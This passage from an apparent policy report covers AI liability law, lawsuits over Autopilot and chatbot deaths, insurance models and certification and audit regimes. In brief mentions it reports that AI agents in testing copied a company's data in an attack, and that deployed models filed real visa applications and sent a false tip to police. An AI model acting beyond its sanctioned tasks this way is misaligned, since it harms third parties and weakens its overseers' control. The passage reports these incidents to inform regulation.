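Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In September, Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) counted twelve member states with draft laws and seven that had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith lists five more, including Spain, with no known public progress, which leaves three of the 27. Austria, one of the seven, published a draft in October but had not sent a bill to parliament when Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) last described its progress. If a country is late, an injured person can't rely on the directive directly against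 a company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The person may also be able to sue the state for the delay.

### What the withdrawn AI liability proposal would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order both providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty, a court could have presumed that this breach led to the AI's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

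The proposal would have done most for people whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't help. Suppose an employer ignores a hiring tool's instructions and the tool rejects a woman because of her ethnicity. She has no product liability claim, because the directive's list of damage doesn't include discrimination. Under the proposal, she could have sought the tool's records and relied on the presumption. She can still use anti-discrimination law, which has its own rules to ease proof but doesn't give her the proposal's specific right to evidence about the AI. The man in intensive care would have gained less from the proposal, mainly some help with a claim against the hospital.

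The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the reason was that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. Síkela added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that fines under that Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

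Parliament debated the withdrawal again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. However, the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages.

### Harm by agents that nobody instructed

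The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Hugging Face could not have used the Product Liability Directive after its incident, even if the directive had been in force in July, because Hugging Face is a company and because the agents copied its data instead of destroying it. OpenAI could also argue that it had never put its unreleased model on the market. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that European businesses are not fully protected when large developers run experiments that cause harm.

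American law also leaves it unclear who is responsible when an AI agent acts on its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that liability is the best way to guarantee safety, but the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish in such cases. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

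Weil's warning applies best to a developer that took reasonable care, because victims can already sue a careless one for negligence. Hugging Face could cite as evidence the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the attack.

Two proposals in Congress differ on whether a developer that took reasonable care should still be liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable if it failed to reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold even a careful developer liable for the harm, which would cover Weil's case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

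### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

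Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla for defective design and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for and led drivers to trust it too much. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* reports that a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

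Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups make two main arguments for Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page summarises a brief arguing that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver mainly responsible and that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. The first argument has limited force, because an industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The second is a better argument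 against the size of the award than against liability, since a driver's mistake doesn't make a car's design safe, especially if the design encourages inattention.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court tripled only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the limit would be $129 million and the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. If it tripled the jury's full compensation of about $129 million, which includes the driver's share, the limit would be about $387 million and would not reduce the award.

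According to the Washington Post, Tesla said it didn't have key data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car. A claimant who can't afford such an expert might never get comparable data. The EU's disclosure rule addresses this situation.

Few lawsuits over AI failures reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla confidentially settled a California suit over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a parked fire engine while on Autopilot, as 凤凰网 reported. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading. A settlement compensates a family sooner and without the risk of losing at trial, but the public doesn't see the evidence a trial would have brought out.

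### Lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also sued Google, claiming among other things that it had supplied a component of the product.

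Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She let most claims proceed, but allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of effective age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

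In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that nothing stopped the conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

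The flags could help the Raines show that OpenAI had the information it needed to step in. Causation is harder to prove, because suicide usually has several causes and a jury would have to decide how much difference the chatbot made. The argument about terms of use looks weak if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore them. The EU directive also requires a product to be safe under reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the directive covers software and not information, so a European court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are information, as a developer could argue.

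| Case | Legal theory | Outcome so far | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Defective design, failure to warn | $243 million verdict | Appeal pending |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | No verdict appears to have been reached | OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |

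### How an incident report becomes evidence

A company's liability often depends on what it knew. Suppose that after the near miss on the first night, the hospital's IT desk emailed the supplier that the model had given a very sick patient a low score because her breathing rate was missing. The supplier's support team marked the email as low priority, and three nights later the same fault injured the man.

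Before the email, the supplier might have put the chance of a serious injury at 0.1%, too low to justify a $20,000 precaution. After it, a reasonable engineer might have put the chance at 20% within a week, which made the expected loss $1 million. Withdrawing the update would have cost perhaps $20,000. The man's lawyers can use the email to show that the supplier knew of the danger and did nothing. If they can show that managers read the email and deliberately ignored it, an American jury might add punitive damages.

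Acting on the report would protect the supplier better than having staff put less in writing, which its lawyers may recommend. Putting less in writing is risky because a court can also ask what a company should have known, and a supplier with no system for receiving complaints looks careless. If the supplier had withdrawn the update the next morning, the man would not have been injured, and the email would be evidence that its safety system worked.

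Under American evidence law, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. The rule doesn't protect warnings that came before the injury, and the legal privileges for safety reports cover a company's analysis more readily than the underlying facts.

### Many hands and the nearest human

When hundreds of people contribute to a system, it may be impossible to find one who did enough wrong to deserve the blame. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In the triage case, one engineer wrote the code for missing values, another approved the update, a manager shortened the tests and the hospital cut the night shift. Each can truthfully say that the injury would not have happened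 without what the others did.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an AI system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

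In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over a fatal 2018 crash involving one of its self-driving test cars. In 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had by then criticised Uber's software and management as well as Vasquez, but no manager or engineer faced charges.

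Criminal punishment therefore followed Elish's pattern. But Vasquez did have some control, since Uber employed her to watch the road and brake, and she had been looking at a phone instead. She bore some responsibility, but it was unfair that she was the only person the state punished. Uber also faced some consequences, as it reached a settlement with members of the victim's family.

The Benavides verdict fits Elish's claim less well. The jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility, but only Tesla had to pay punitive damages. Civil law can handle harm that many people contributed to by treating a company as a single defendant and dividing responsibility by percentage. But a prosecutor usually needs a particular person with a guilty state of mind, and the person holding the controls is the easiest to identify.

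Under UK law, a court can convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Senior management's part is harder to prove in large companies.

### When the defendant cannot pay

Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant has no money. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

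A US bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. Injured people usually share what remains with other ordinary creditors. Suppose a company sells for $32 million, $12 million goes to the earlier claims, and ordinary creditors are owed $200 million. Each would receive 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10 million judgment would get $1 million. The buyer can often keep running the product without taking on most of the old claims.

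If a liable company can't pay, insurance or a richer co-defendant may cover the damages, which is one reason to sue a company like Google alongside a start-up. The EU directive also helps victims get paid by making each liable company responsible for the full amount. If nobody can pay, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme.

The prospect of bankruptcy also makes companies less careful. Suppose a company with $32 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion in harm, and could remove the risk for $2 million. The precaution would prevent an expected $10 million in harm. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $320,000 and it saves money by doing nothing. Stricter liability would not change this calculation, because the company would already lose everything if the harm occurred.

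### The nuclear model

Governments faced the same problem in the 1950s, when a reactor accident could have cost far more than any power company owned. They responded with laws that channelled liability to the plant's operator, usually without proof of fault, so victims didn't have to work out which supplier had made a mistake. The operator had to carry insurance, and the state or the industry as a whole provided further money above a certain amount.

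In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the law requires Congress to consider further measures but does not guarantee payment. Victims can sue others besides the operator, but the compensation comes from the same pool of money.

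*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the law would cap the liability, and developers would have to insure against it. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. In a companion paper, Trout proposes that the state insure losses too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk.

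Channelling works well for a reactor because one operator controls it, but control over AI is more spread out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and notes critics' objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect, and developed largely by private actors. If a criminal group modifies an open-weight model and attacks a power grid, it isn't obvious that the original developer is the "operator". Making the developer solely liable could also give a careless deployer less reason to take precautions. Hatz replies that precedents can be useful even where they don't transfer, because the differences show what has to change. An AI liability law could channel liability to the developer for models it runs itself and use other rules for copies it no longer controls.

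Insurers would struggle to price cover for AI failures because they have little data on catastrophic ones, and one flaw could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. If no insurer would sell cover, a legal requirement to insure could stop AI development unless the state intervened.

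A cap on liability also leaves the public to bear any loss above it. Japan does not cap nuclear operators' liability, but the operator of the Fukushima plant had to arrange only ¥120 billion of insurance cover. Compensation after the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, so the required cover was about 1% of the loss, and the state had to provide most of the money up front.

Weil proposes a different way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate afterwards. If a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk, a court would add punitive damages for it. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million, and a 10% chance of first causing a small accident. If the court awarded $100 million in punitive damages after the small accident, the developer's expected payment would equal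 the expected loss. The calculation depends on probabilities nobody can estimate well, and American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. If the small accident caused $1 million in damage, Weil's proposal would require a hundred times that amount, so it would probably need a new law.

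## Certification and audit before and after failures

Certification and audit are meant to find faults before a system hurts someone, or to check afterwards that the company has fixed them. Liability, by contrast, makes the company pay for harm its system has already done. An auditor compares evidence about a system or company with stated criteria. Certification is written confirmation from a recognised body that a product, organisation or person meets such criteria.

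### What different certificates promise

| Subject | Example | What the certificate means | What it doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | An aircraft's type certificate | The design met set requirements when the regulator assessed it | That later versions will, or that customers will use it as intended |
| Management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has working procedures for managing AI | That any particular AI system is safe |
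| Person | A qualification in AI governance | The holder passed a test of knowledge or skill | That the employer will take the holder's advice |

A hospital that buys a triage model might see three kinds of certificate in the supplier's brochure. Only the product certificate concerns the software itself, and it provides little evidence about the latest update unless someone has tested that update.

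ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main standard for AI management systems. It requires managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess each system's risks and likely effects on people, choose from a list of 38 controls, and justify any they leave out. The organisation must also audit itself and correct the failings it finds.

An outside certification body first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records. It normally returns every year and repeats the full audit after three years. The certificate covers only a stated scope, which may be a single product line. If the triage supplier's procedure required a review of every update, the auditor would look for signed reviews. If the procedure did not cover missing values, the supplier could pass the audit with the fault still in its software.

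Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. The following year, its models filed real visa applications and sent a false tip to the police. The standard requires a process for dealing with failures, not an absence of them, so these incidents don't show that the certificate was wrong. An auditor could usefully check whether Anthropic changed its controls afterwards.

### How a high-risk system gets its CE marking

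The EU regulates high-risk AI as a product. Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, logging and human oversight. Once those requirements apply, from December 2027 for most uses, a company that sells a hiring tool will go through these steps:

1. It confirms that recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
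2. It sets up a quality management system and writes technical documentation on the tool's purpose, design, data and test results.
3. It checks its own work. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality system, compares the documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.
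4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. For some other systems, the provider needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the text from before the 2026 amendments.

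| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | The provider |
| AI in products with their own safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires |

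If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The triage model would probably need a notified body, because medical device law requires one for most software that guides treatment.

A notified body reviews the quality system and the technical documentation, according to VDE, a German testing and standards organisation. It can also ask for the training data, run its own tests and, if necessary, examine the model. The Commission may later extend this outside assessment to uses such as hiring, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Incident reports would be the obvious evidence for that decision.

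### The late standards

The Act sets general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without specifying how to measure it. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks the system breaks the rules has to show why.

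The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, and delivery is expected in the second half of 2026. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation could not be addressed until the standard's next version.

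CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July, on quality management. The standard has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. But it covers the company's procedures, not the requirements for the system itself, so it doesn't allow a facial recognition company to assess its own product.

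The speed of standards development has also raised concerns about who writes the rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in late November to make the process more open. In practice, the standards determine how much testing is enough, which is partly a political question.

The Commission wanted the high-risk obligations to start only once standards were ready. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, the Council and Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates. If the remaining standards are late again, providers will have to justify their own methods, and authorities will have to judge each one separately.

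### When a certified system fails

A system with a CE marking can still be taken off the market. Suppose employers discover that a hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants. If the provider has reason to think that the tool breaks the EU AI Act's rules, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool, and tell its customers. The authority that receives the incident report can investigate. If it finds a breach, it can give the provider up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the tool, and can ban it if the provider fails to act.

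The authority can also demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. A notified body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

A system repaired after a failure may need a new assessment, because Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires one after any "substantial modification". This rule prevents a company from using an old approval to sell a different product, but a provider might choose a small patch over a thorough redesign to avoid repeating the assessment.

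### Why machine learning strains certification

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and measure whether their tests have run all the code. In a neural network, no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "rank patients with sepsis first". Almost any input runs the same code, so one test could run nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about how the model would rank other patients.

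Developers therefore rely on test data, which may differ from the data a system receives in use. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the software company Epic's widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure at the University of Michigan's hospital was 63%. Random scoring would achieve 50%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

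Updating a model also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because their results apply only to the version tested. If the triage model makes no serious errors on 3,000 representative patient records, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its serious error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That test could not have detected the mishandling of missing breathing rates, which a later update introduced.

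Requiring a full assessment of every update would delay updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce them. The FDA and Europe's aviation regulator have each developed an alternative.

### The FDA's pre-approved change plans

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, they can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance describes three parts. For the triage model, they might look like this:

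- **Description of modifications.** Every six months, the supplier will retrain the model on recent patients. It won't add new kinds of input or extend the model to children.
- **Modification protocol.** The supplier specifies where the data will come from, how it will retrain the model and what the new version must achieve. For example, the model must flag at least 95% of patients who later need intensive care, in every age group. The protocol also explains how hospitals will learn of the update.
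- **Impact assessment.** The supplier explains the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests control those risks.

If the new version flags 96% of these patients in every group and passes the other tests, the supplier can release it without asking the FDA again. If it flags only 93% of patients over 80, the supplier can't release it under the plan.

Under the plan, the regulator reviews the method of updating rather than each update, which suits software that changes often. But the tests would have caught the missing-value fault only if the protocol had included records with missing values. The supplier also runs the tests itself, so a careless or dishonest one could release a version that should have failed.

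If the plan allows each update to perform one percentage point worse than the one before, the model could lose five points in five updates without breaking the plan. A good protocol therefore compares every version with the one the FDA originally authorised.

Similarly, the AI Act doesn't count changes to a system that continues to learn after sale as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment.

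### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on how developers build the model. It calls its method learning assurance and described it in detail in a 2024 concept paper. Since engineers can't trace a requirement to a line of code, they trace it to the data and the training process. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the process would work roughly as follows:

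1. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will work, such as daylight, paved runways and visibility above five kilometres.
2. It turns these into requirements for the data. The images must represent all the conditions, and the developer must keep the test images separate from those used in training.
3. It trains the model, records its choices, and shows that the model also performs well on images it hasn't seen.
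4. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change the results.
5. Independent reviewers check the data and confirm that there is evidence for every requirement.

EASA draws these steps as a W, because the developer verifies the model once after training and again after conversion. The system should also detect when it is outside its defined conditions, so the pilot knows not to rely on it.

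The hardest step is showing that the data are complete. Ten conditions with four possible values each produce 4^10, or more than a million, combinations. No developer can photograph them all, so it has to argue that its sample is good enough.

EASA's paper covers systems that assist or work alongside people, and assumes that the model stops learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal guidance based on this work. The approach would suit a triage model, because a supplier can describe its patients and inputs. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot or agent, because nobody can list the conditions in which people will use it.

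### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's certification system failed in the 2010s. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS did not use machine learning, but its history is relevant to any certification system in which a company pays the people who check its product.

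The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of an aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. Several official inquiries examined the result:

- An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough and that nobody had evaluated it as a complete function. It also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.
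- A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew this but didn't tell the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who replied had perceived undue pressure.
- The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development without sending the FAA an updated safety assessment. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

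The FAA also responded weakly to the first crash. It estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

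AI developers mostly hire outside firms, whose staff they can't dismiss or promote. But a developer can switch firms the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The MCAS case also suggests that independence isn't enough. An auditor needs to be told about changes made after the first assessment, and should report serious findings directly to the regulator.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected factories for a different arrangement, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment doesn't isolate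 the effect of payment because it changed several things at once, but a law on AI audits could adopt all the changes together.

### Audit mandates for frontier developers

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to adopt such a requirement, in a law signed by Governor JB Pritzker in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would have two levels of audit. Its reporting rules would also cover a loss of control that injured nobody.

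| | SB 1047 | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | Audits start in 2028 | Bill in committee | Bill in committee |
| Main test | Compliance with the bill's safety rules | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
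| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Auditor | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer from licensed organisations |
| Official access to the full report | Attorney general, on request | No explicit right | Unclear | Yes |

In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. An auditor could therefore describe a serious weakness in a passage that the state never reads. The engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends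 on the audit's result, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor.

A developer writes its own safety framework, so it can pass an audit more easily by promising less. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses this for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, would judge whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. This is more useful than checking whether the company followed its own rules, but there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the remaining risk.

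The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. After a critical safety incident, the government could order an extra assessment. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the verifier would have to say so within a week. These rules respond well to the two failures in the MCAS case, where the regulator didn't learn of a change and the aircraft kept its approval after a crash.

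Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than lawmakers can write rules, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. The bill lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, and requires a yearly review of whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But it also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so losing the licence would be nearly the only penalty for careless work. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action.

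In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that audits commissioned by a company aren't enough. Outside auditors such as journalists, academics and campaigners choose their own questions and can publish what they find, but they often lack access and risk being sued. Raji and colleagues want a national incident reporting system to help decide what needs auditing, and an oversight board to accredit auditors. Accredited outsiders would get legal protection and access that the company couldn't refuse. They would probably see less of a developer's internal records than a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer couldn't replace them.

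### Whether audits find problems

Outside audits have found serious faults in AI products, and publicity can lead companies to fix them. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that facial analysis software from three companies often misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies weren't chosen at random, but the difference suggests that being named in an audit contributed to the improvement.

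Legal mandates have a weaker record so far. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether their tool is covered, so a missing report may mean the employer didn't use such a tool, thought the law didn't apply, or ignored the law.

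Even a well-run audit of a frontier developer can't currently rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more internal information and examine the whole company. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would gain from more audits, but admitting these limits goes against that interest, which makes their account more credible.

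Critics worry that certification makes people less careful. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had a European quality certificate for breast implants that it secretly filled with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that certified the company, announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the implants. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device law now requires surprise visits.

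A hospital could make a similar mistake by skipping a trial on its own patients because the triage model has a CE marking. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The triage model's certificate could name the software version and the kinds of patients in the test data. It would then have lapsed with the faulty update unless the supplier had tested the new version, and the hospital would have had a reason to keep the nurse's check.

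## Safety culture in organisations that build and use AI

A certificate can require a nurse to check the patients whom a triage model ranks low, but whether tired night-shift staff do this carefully depends on the hospital's safety culture. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk, bad news and its own mistakes.

### From Chernobyl to the night shift

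The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its report on the April 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor exploded during a test. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, the operators had put the reactor into a state that virtually guaranteed an accident. Yet on several vital points they had broken no rule because none existed, and nobody had told the operating organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

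The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines a safety culture as characteristics and attitudes in an organisation that ensure safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Managers provide the framework, such as clear responsibilities and enough staff. Everyone who works within it has to stay alert, because people can follow good procedures mechanically and still miss a danger.

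In the hospital with the faulty triage model, a good safety culture would have four working parts:

- Safety has priority. The hospital postpones the update if it can't spare staff for a trial run.
- People report problems. The nurse who rescues the woman on the first night tells the IT desk and the supplier, even though the patient came to no harm.
- People question assumptions. Somebody asks why such a sick patient ranked near the bottom, instead of supposing that the model knew best.
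- The organisation learns. The other shifts hear about the case the next morning and stop relying on the ranking until the supplier finds the fault.

With these habits, the staff would probably have caught the man's infection on the fourth night.

An organisation can give safety priority and still pursue other goals. The US nuclear regulator's definition of safety culture, which the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) quotes, asks leaders and staff to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The Union adds that the regulator needs such a culture too.

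### Just culture and the disabled monitor

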